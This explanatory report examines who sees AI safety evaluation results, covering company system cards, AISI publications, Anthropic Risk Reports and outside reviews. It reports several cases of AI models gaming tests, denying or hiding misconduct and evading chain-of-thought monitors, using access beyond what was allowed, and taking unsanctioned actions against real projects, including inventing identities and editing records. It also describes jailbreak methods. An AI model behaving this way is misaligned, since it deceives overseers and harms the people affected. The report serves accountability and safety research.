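# Public reporting or private briefing: who sees the results of AI safety evaluations

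## What does an AI safety evaluation produce, and who can see the result?

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The companies that build advanced models run these tests, as do government bodies (chiefly Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, and a centre in the US Commerce Department) and a handful of independent organisations. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the company releases the model to the public.

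A company may publish the results of a safety evaluation in a system card, the document that reports its tests of a model, usually at release. It may instead share them with selected officials or partners in a private briefing, with no public version. Some results never leave the company. Outsiders can seldom get the results by repeating the test themselves, because they have neither the unreleased model nor a version of it without safeguards.

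### What comes out of a test

An evaluation produces scores, transcripts, a judgement against a threshold, and a list of flaws to repair.

Scores are the simplest of these. In a "capture the flag" task, the model has to find an item that testers have hidden in a target computer, and software can check whether it succeeded. Written answers are harder to mark. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the institute's first year, describes using a language model to grade answers against a marking scheme that experts wrote, and checking its grades against human experts' marks. A score also needs a baseline, so AISI compares models with people (experts or novices, depending on the danger) or with other models.

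A transcript records what the model wrote and which commands it ran. It is long and often dangerous to publish, but it lets someone else check whether a success was genuine. A model that exploited a bug in the test may get the same score as one that broke into the target.

People then have to decide what the scores mean. AISI uses "capability threshold" for an ability that indicates potentially severe risk, is testable, and should trigger some protective action. It aimed to define in advance which results would count as crossing each threshold, but was still working towards this in that first year. The list of flaws is more practical, because if a certain kind of request gets past the model's refusals, the developer can try to fix this before release.

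How reliable these results are depends on the effort behind them. AISI's lightest tier of testing was automated and took a few days, while its heaviest used expert attackers and sometimes studies with human volunteers, and could take several weeks. The institute warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. Testers may also fail to elicit everything a model can do, so a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

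### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do without restrictions. AISI's Zero Energy is a simulated company network for testing hacking skill. The model starts on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no login, and must recover the scrambled password of an administrator in the research division. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results AISI released on 1 December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not describe the models in public use, where the safeguards are on.

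Behaviour tests measure what a model does when it has a choice. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which AISI gave five of the most advanced models a set of cyber tasks and looked for cheating. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

In a safeguard test, the tester plays the attacker. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, for example, the tester rewords the request, breaks it into innocent-looking pieces or presents it as fiction, and records how much work it takes to get the model to comply.

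Readers can easily mistake one kind of result for another. The Zero Energy result does not show whether someone with an ordinary account could get GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company, because that depends on the safeguards AISI had removed. A company that publishes only its safeguard results may leave readers with no idea what would happen if those safeguards failed.

### The testers and their access

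The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. It publishes some of its findings.

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its job as leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), put the center's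 budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research.

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both the company and the government. METR, a Californian non-profit, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research, which started in London, looks for deception and hidden aims in models.

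All of these bodies rely on voluntary access to test unreleased models, which the company grants by agreement and can withdraw. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated earlier agreements, so all five major American developers were participating, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It had no permanent legal standing, and Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would have provided it.

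Testers can also have more or less access to a model. AISI wanted the version meant for release, a second version without the training to refuse, and the ability to turn safeguards on and off. It also wanted permission to fine-tune the model (give it extra training on particular tasks), regular talks with the company's own testers, access to the company's internal results, enough time to report back before release, and guarantees that the company would not log AISI's test questions. A tester who gets only the guarded version for three days can report the results accurately, but the test will be weak.

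### One finding and its audiences

In an invented example, a company tests an unreleased model against the software that runs a water utility's pumps. With safeguards off, the model takes control of the pumps in 14 of 50 runs. In 3 of those 50, it also deletes the log entries that recorded its actions and denies this when a tester asks. With safeguards on, it refuses the task, but it complies in 9 of 40 attempts when the request is disguised as routine maintenance.

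The results of an AI safety evaluation can go to company staff, a third-party evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, a government agency, the security services, legislators, selected partners, and the public, who may see a summary or the full results. This list runs from the inside outwards, but results can skip some of these audiences or reach them in another order.

**Company staff** have all 50 transcripts, the earlier versions of the model, and the messages where colleagues argued about whether 14 in 50 crosses the company's threshold, though executives probably see only a summary slide.

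**The third-party evaluator** has two weeks and completes 20 runs. It confirms that the model can seize the pumps. If the model deletes logs in 6 per cent of runs, there is about a 29 per cent chance (0.94^20) that the evaluator never sees this behaviour, which is the most disturbing part of the finding. The company has no duty to mention it in this case, and the agreement lets the company decide which results the evaluator may publish.

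**A government agency** can bring knowledge that the evaluator lacks, such as who has tried to attack water systems before. NIST reported that developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, and that its agreements support testing in classified settings. The agency in the example reproduces the attack and the maintenance trick, then sends its report to a short list of colleagues. In its first year, AISI divided its staff into groups with named members and "need-to-know" access, and used code names for companies and individual tests. Such rules protect trade secrets and dangerous details, but they can also keep a result from an official in another part of government who is responsible for water.

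**The security services** care about which pumps are vulnerable and which hostile group could reach them. CAISI already works with experts from across government through the TRAINS Taskforce. These experts can add to what is known about the attack, but the deleted logs may drop out, because they bear on whether to trust the model with ordinary office work, which is not a security service's concern. The whole result may also become secret. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that analysts thought CAISI would be unlikely to keep sharing findings with the public and outside researchers if security agencies gained more control. Secrecy is not inevitable, though. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design of Zero Energy, and after AISI published the result, it advised organisations publicly. According to Infosecurity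 Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that advice included dealing with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

Legislators get a one-hour private briefing, where they hear that the model has "significant cyber capability" and that the company is dealing with it. They see no transcripts, and if the material is secret, they cannot repeat it to voters.

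**Selected partners** might include the utilities that run the software, or a friendly government's testing body (AISI and its American counterpart agreed early on to do joint testing). A selected utility receives a software fix and a deadline for installing it, but a utility that was overlooked receives nothing. Unless someone tells the selected utility that an AI model found the flaw, it has no reason to question the security of its other systems.

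The public gets one sentence in the system card, stating that the model showed improved cyber skills and that the company has strengthened its safeguards. The sentence is true, but readers could not infer the 14 runs, the 9 successful tricks or the deleted logs from it. A full report would include these details and the test conditions, and could still leave out the steps of the attack.

Press coverage can leave out details even when the full results are public, as it did with Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours. That was the fastest run. The median was about 15 hours, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported below its headline. AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than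 intended. Because AISI published a technical report, readers could correct the headline figure and weigh the router problem, which the sentence in the invented system card would not let them do.

### Informing an official and answering to the public

None of this settles who has to answer for a model. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a minister, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. Consequences range from fines and vetoes to bad publicity. They need only be possible, but for Bovens that possibility separates accountability from handing over information without commitment.

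Accountability is public above all when it is open. *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability* (Bovens, 2006), the longer working paper behind the article, requires that the account be open to the general public rather than given behind closed doors. Bovens wrote mainly about public institutions, but extended the idea to private bodies that exercise public privileges or receive public money, and to matters of public interest. The idea fits a government testing agency easily but an AI company less neatly, and the case for including a company rests on how many people its models affect. Public accountability for AI evaluations therefore means that those who build or test models must explain themselves to the public, take questions, and face possible consequences.

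A private briefing can meet much of Bovens's definition and still fail on openness. Suppose the water-pump company briefs the agency, the agency asks hard questions, and the company delays its release because it fears losing government contracts. The company has answered to the agency. But the agency is also an actor, because it decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. In a democracy, it owes an account of that decision to a minister, who owes one to parliament, whose members owe one to voters. If nobody further along that chain knows the finding exists, nobody can ask whether the agency judged well, and no one answers to the public for what the government does with the finding.

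A company can publish evaluation results without being held accountable for them. If it writes a system card voluntarily, it chooses what to include. It need not answer readers' questions, and a bad result may have no consequences for it. Bovens argued that transparency is not enough for accountability because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. In his account, public reports lead to debate only if a journalist, an interest group or "a lonely Internet activist" notices them and prompts a body such as a parliamentary committee to act.

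Bad publicity can itself be a consequence, and Bovens counted it as one. He also allowed that an obligation may be informal or self-imposed, as with voluntary audits, so a company that grants access voluntarily can still be held accountable. But this arrangement is fragile, because a company that can withdraw access can end the questioning when the answers become awkward. Publicity has force only when outsiders understand the result and can penalize the company for it, by taking their business elsewhere or pressing a legislature to act.

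Bovens proposed several standards for judging such arrangements, and they can lead to different conclusions. The private briefing about the pumps does badly on democratic control. It may do well at helping an organisation learn from its mistakes, since the company hears about the maintenance trick and can block it. Even for learning, though, a public account has the advantage of also reaching others in the same position, such as a rival developer whose model is vulnerable to the same trick.

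## What do AI companies publish about their own models, and what do they hold back?

Companies write their own system cards, so the most informative parts are those where outsiders took part or where the company reported something against its own interest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, has examples of both. OpenAI described Astra as the most capable model it had broadly released.

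### How OpenAI reached its verdicts

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the top level, for cybersecurity; High, the next level down, for biology and chemistry; and below High for self-improvement.

The biology verdict shows how staff turn scores into a level. A model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI tests for this indirectly, for example with problems about laboratory work that has gone wrong. One test has 322 virology questions. OpenAI set its threshold at 31 per cent because the expert at the 78th percentile, among 36 who tried it, scored 30.8 per cent. Astra scored 55.8 per cent.

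A model that refuses to answer a question may still know the answer, so OpenAI reports a second score that counts every refusal as a success. On a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63 to 90 per cent, above the 80 per cent threshold. With refusals counted this way, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI published both scores and the threshold, so a biologist who thinks the rule is too cautious can challenge it.

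The thresholds for the Critical level in biology are less firm. OpenAI introduced three new tests for that level and set their thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, a process it acknowledged was difficult. Astra stayed below all three thresholds. OpenAI also retired an older test in which the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target. Staff who read the transcripts found a flaw that the scores alone would not have revealed. A variable in the test environment had "single_true" in its name, and some earlier versions of the model had worked out from it that each set held only one right answer.

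OpenAI puts its evidence on safeguards in an internal Safeguards Report. A Safety Advisory Group used that report to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decided the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. The public card summarizes the report but omits details that OpenAI considered unsuitable for disclosure, such as information that might help attackers.

Companies also revise cards after publication. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores on 22 September because it had misconfigured the tests. It also reran several behaviour tests in updated versions. In one of these tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a blocked command in 5 per cent of runs in the original version and 7.3 per cent in the new one. OpenAI logged these changes at the top of the card.

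Some revisions change how a report describes a company's promises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally described a commitment covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic later changed this to "all future frontier models", saying that the new wording matched the original promise. The new wording would allow Anthropic to exclude models it does not consider frontier.

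### What OpenAI reported and withheld

The most damaging disclosure in the Astra card concerns OpenAI's ability to monitor the model. Astra writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and OpenAI has another AI system check this for signs of misconduct. The check works only if the reasoning is honest and complete. To test how far models could control what they wrote in their reasoning, OpenAI told them to reason in odd ways, such as in alternating capital and small letters. For passages of roughly a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent.

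OpenAI then told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's actual monitoring system caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

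This admission affects the rest of the card, because a capability score is informative only if the model tried. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly obtained these results by instructing the model to evade its monitors. In one test, though, Astra wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI merely mentioned a monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions in the first place.

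OpenAI withheld other material for understandable reasons. Its experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without any hints. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers but did not publicly name the products or explain the attacks, since some systems might remain unpatched. It also withheld three detailed biological attack scenarios, which it showed to selected outsiders for feedback.

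OpenAI has withheld details that support its most serious verdict, the Critical rating, which depends on how Astra performs against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts saw a successful attack on such a target, but Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, did not. These results do not contradict each other, because the two groups used different targets and methods, but outsiders cannot yet examine OpenAI's evidence, which is the stronger of the two. OpenAI had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since it had to add safeguards because of the rating. Readers would have more reason to be suspicious if a company had used hidden evidence to reach a reassuring verdict.

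Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI gives assurances that readers cannot test. Astra scored 78 per cent on a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research. OpenAI described this as below its threshold for High self-improvement capability, but did not give the threshold in the text. It promised not to accept a decline in monitoring "beyond a limit", but did not state the limit. It also reported that its own searches had found new ways round the cyber safeguards and that it had put mitigations in place, but gave no count of them.

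### Outside testers in a company's document

OpenAI named five outside testers in the main part of the card: Irregular, AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio (a non-profit that works on biological risks) and Gray Swan (which builds tools for attacking AI systems). Four other organisations, which OpenAI did not name, looked for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals).

| Tester | Access or conditions | A main finding about Astra |
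|---|---|---|
| AISI | Simulated tools and networks; limited time for the monitoring tests | Attacked forbidden targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out |
| Apollo Research | Three days, two of them with fast access to a near-final version and its reasoning | Falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs; GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 |
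| SecureBio | Versions with and without refusal training; safeguard filters off for capability tests | With safeguards on, refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse |
| Irregular | Isolated test systems without public internet access | Solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real software and hardware; GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 |
| Gray Swan | A version with safeguards on | Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5 per cent of scenarios; for GPT-5.6 Sol, 27 per cent |
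| Four unnamed organisations | A testing interface that showed which safeguard had blocked a request | Found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |

Apollo warned against reading its results as the large improvement they appear to show. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of the test in 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at a higher one. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo believed the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment (a match between its aims and those of its developers). Apollo also lacked access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of the older GPT-5.5.

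AISI also could not complete its tests of whether Astra evades monitors during long tasks, so it made no claim about how well the model could be monitored overall. It did find that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.6 Sol could. Monitors that rely on reading a model's reasoning cannot check work done this way. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

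To its credit, OpenAI included these caveats, but they appear deep in the card. In the overview at the front, OpenAI described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but did not mention that Astra had attacked forbidden targets in 12 per cent of AISI's runs with the less explicit instructions. In those attacks, Astra wrote malicious code for other people's projects and invented identities to get it accepted. Both statements can be true, because the first compares two models and the second describes Astra alone. AISI was unsure how much Astra's suspicion that the targets were simulated had influenced its behaviour. But anyone who read only OpenAI's *Safety overview*, a separate web page with the same opening points, would not learn about these attacks.

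The card mostly summarizes the testers' results in the third person, with phrases such as AISI "found" and Apollo "believes". One sentence in the AISI passage begins "We note", but it is unclear whether "we" means AISI or OpenAI. OpenAI does not explain in the card who drafted the summaries, whether the testers approved them or who could cut a finding. When a company prints a critical result in its card, readers can tell that it was willing to publish that result, but not whether it left out others.

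The four unnamed organisations are even harder to assess. OpenAI described long-standing relationships with them and argued that testers who know its systems find weaknesses more efficiently. That is plausible, and these testers could see more of the safeguards than an ordinary customer can. But a company that depends on repeat business from OpenAI may hesitate to embarrass it, and readers cannot investigate this without knowing who the testers are.

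### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic also publishes system cards with new models, and the blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called one of OpenAI's earlier cards stingy compared with Anthropic's. Long cards can still be hard to use. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on an earlier judgement that another model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying traits. Readers who doubt the judgement on Fable 5 have to look for the evidence in an older document.

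One card can also cover two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a safeguard result for Fable may not apply to Mythos.

Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, in which it assesses the danger from its models as a group. The rules for these reports are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary policy that the company last revised in July 2026. A report comes out every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model. In each one Anthropic must describe its test results and protections, estimate the remaining risk, explain why the benefits justify that risk, and review cases where its practice departed from the previous report. The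 policy doesn't require Anthropic to give a comparable defense of the decision to go ahead in a card.

Anthropic may redact a Risk Report to comply with the law, protect trade secrets, keep dangerous information from attackers or protect people's privacy, and its policy allows other reasons. Since July it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. The first *Risk Report* under the new policy is more than 100 pages long, and one entry in its table of contents reads only "[Appendix redacted]".

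Employees provide a partial check on this. Anthropic must show the complete report to at least 200 of them, and they can object if the public version misleads. Before July, all employees with regular clearance were entitled to the complete report. Anthropic said it made the change because the company had grown and some of the material was sensitive. It has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

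### Who may publish an outside review

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for outside reviewers to read the private version of a Risk Report and publish their own assessment. Anthropic bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. It also bars teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation, which might exclude some commercial jailbreak testers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, must approve the choice of reviewer.

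Anthropic has committed not to restrict what reviewers publish, including complaints about its own conduct during the review, unless they would reveal confidential information such as trade secrets, national security matters or a model's size and cost. It also asks them to say whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements with the report, so readers can learn that a redaction is important even though they can't see the text.

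This gives Anthropic no general veto, but the policy does not specify who decides whether a particular fact is confidential. If Anthropic decides, it could block an awkward detail by calling it a trade secret, though the reviewer could still publish an objection in general terms.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows how such a review can work. It covers the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research, meaning AI systems doing the work of AI researchers. METR lists the private material it used: five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark each place where private evidence had influenced its conclusions. It published the review as its own document, so readers can compare it with Anthropic's account.

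Document review also has limits, because the policy promises reviewers the report and some answers to follow-up questions, but not access to the models. Apollo ran its own experiments on Astra, so it could find behaviour that OpenAI had missed. A reviewer with only a Risk Report can find errors in the reasoning, but may be unable to tell that a test was badly designed or never run. The OpenAI and Anthropic arrangements therefore fill different gaps. The most informative arrangement would let an evaluator test the model and publish the results in its own name.

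Anthropic has promised to work towards regular public reviews, which it calls an experiment, but its policy requires it to commission a full review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research.

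The trust can also ask for a review in other cases, a power Anthropic gave it in April 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the trust did not use this power for the August report and thinks it should next time.

Even a review that goes ahead may arrive after the decision it concerns. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report and any plans that depend on it, then send the report to the board and the trust. The outside reviewer receives it within a week after that, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the models may already be in use. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

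### Models that stay inside the company

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. These models can write the company's code and have access to its systems, so they can do harm even if no one outside the company uses them.

OpenAI described its internal use of Astra on the day it released the model. It had encrypted the stored versions, monitored all work in which Astra used tools, and set up alerts to people who could stop that work. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and its use was then restricted for a period. OpenAI introduced some of these controls after an incident involving earlier models and the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI did not give the pass marks for the alignment tests, the length of the restricted period, or how many times someone had to intervene.

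OpenAI did provide figures from a simulation. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had earlier given to AI coding agents and had Astra redo the last step of each, while another model simulated the computer systems' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for serious misconduct, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags. In one case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages without asking permission. These results are more informative than a general assurance, but they come from a rerun of old tasks and don't show what Astra did in live use at OpenAI.

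Anthropic's policy covers some models that the public cannot use. A Risk Report must include an internal model if Anthropic has determined that its risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Models that carry out large-scale research with full autonomy always qualify. If Anthropic concludes that such a model's risks go significantly beyond all those it has analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The deadline depends on Anthropic's own judgement, however, and the company can omit an internal model from its reports if it considers the model no more dangerous than its predecessors.

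Another gap is that each report describes the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, as thezvi noted, and Anthropic published its card for Opus 5 nine days after that date. From the report, thezvi could only guess why one system, "Model 2", was unreleased. Anthropic might have built it for specialised internal work or considered it too capable or dangerous to release.

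## How does Britain's AI Security Institute decide what to publish?

AISI tests some of the same models that companies describe in their system cards, and it can publish its findings under its own name. In February 2024, three months after it opened, it set out its publication policy in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. Under this policy, AISI aims to publish "a select portion" of its results and withholds proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate a test.

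### Who makes the decision

AISI did not state in that policy who selects the results or who settles disagreements about them. The grounds for withholding results are broad, because a company is the natural judge of what is proprietary and almost any finding about a dangerous ability could count as sensitive. AISI is part of a government department, so ministers presumably make the final decision.

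The government had promised more openness. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper that the science and technology department (DSIT) presented to Parliament, gave governments a key role in "providing publicly accountable evaluations". The department complained that most tests of advanced models took place inside companies, where neither governments nor anyone else could verify the results. But the paper gave AISI no duty to publish. The institute would share its findings "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, companies, foreign partners and the public. It would not be a regulator or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

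The agreements that give AISI its access do not appear to be public. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) calls the company's own agreement voluntary. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists helping governments understand AI's risks and helping developers strengthen their security as the purposes of the same work, but not informing the public.

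Outsiders also don't know whether a company can read AISI's drafts or object to them. Companies probably see something in advance, since AISI tells them about flaws so that they can make repairs. But without seeing the agreements, outsiders can't tell whether companies can only correct errors or can also block publication.

Even the fact that a test took place may be confidential. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a parliamentary question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. He said the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models AISI is testing or can use, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results "where possible" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

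### From colour names to company names

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, covering five models it called red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* reported that the models came from "major labs" but that their names and versions were unknown. Several of the models could answer expert chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates, and basic jailbreaks worked on all five.

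The public could already use these models. Hiding their names may have kept attackers from choosing the weakest one, but it also prevented customers from avoiding that model and journalists from questioning the company that made it. By then, AISI had also tested at least one model before its release. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair called the published figures "headline results" and promised to share more about the pre-deployment tests "in due course".

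In autumn 2024, AISI began naming the models in its published evaluations. It had agreed in April to work with its American counterpart, and AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* mentions "several joint testing exercises" since then. The two institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Because these reports named the models, anyone could compare a government's account of a model with the company's.

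After the o1 report, AISI went 11 months without publishing a similar one. Its blog lists every post, usually with a one-line summary, and no title or summary between that report and 26 November 2025 presents results for a named company model. The institute published a good deal in that period, but mainly on methods, research plans and general questions such as whether chatbots misinform voters. The November post covered tests for misalignment in Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

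In December 2025 AISI published the Frontier AI Trends Report, its first public overview of two years of testing. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government wanted to improve transparency and public understanding, and AISI also uses its findings in daily dealings with companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. The report therefore summarised results that these other audiences had been receiving all along.

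AISI's findings describe models in general. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time this took had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations. Protection also varied widely between systems. This kind of overview shows a trend, and it gave Parliament a reason to care about one, but it is much less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether the model it has just bought is weakly protected.

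AISI publicly revised its estimates of AI progress when they proved too slow. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and in May it reported that two new models had "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

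### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

One of those two models was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered it so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software, and sceptics suspected the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes how its researchers gathered all the public evidence they could find to settle whether it was. Such a check is more useful when some of the evidence comes from a tester with no commercial interest in the result.

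AISI had published its own evaluation that month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. The first is a set of capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. AISI averaged five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens in each.

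The second test, called The Last Ones, simulated an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

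AISI published the number of runs, the token budgets and the range of results for each model, and described the network in a separate paper. Readers who know some statistics can use these figures to judge how uncertain the results are. With only ten attempts, 3 successes give a standard 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 65 per cent, so the model's true success rate may be far from 30 per cent.

AISI also reported that Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial systems. The simulated networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not claim that the model could break into a well-defended company.

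The post has no transcripts, and its text does not include the number of expert tasks on which the 73 per cent is based. It covers only hacking, so readers cannot tell from it whether AISI also tested the model's knowledge of biology or its honesty.

Publication also let readers check whether AISI followed its plans. In April, AISI promised future tests on hardened networks, including some with active monitoring and real-time responses to an attack. In December, its Zero Energy network had stronger protections, including automated defences on individual machines, but still no human or AI security team to respond to an intruder, Help Net Security reported. According to Engadget, AISI had expected every model released in 2026 to fail on Zero Energy, so publishing the results also meant admitting that its forecast was wrong.

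### The August incident report

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that went wrong. In late July, AISI compared an existing simulated network with a new one by running seven models on the two networks, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the models live internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the companies' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking.

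In 10 of the runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project, and when people challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

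AISI stressed that the overwhelming majority of runs (112 out of 122) had gone as intended. But it also broke the figures down by model, which shows that the misbehaviour occurred mostly in one model's runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had 44 runs between them and no such actions.

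These rates need careful interpretation because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and AISI traced most of the actions to one sustained effort by Mythos 5. In some runs, AISI also misconfigured the instructions, so the agent believed it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI doubted that this fully explained the behavior, since some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

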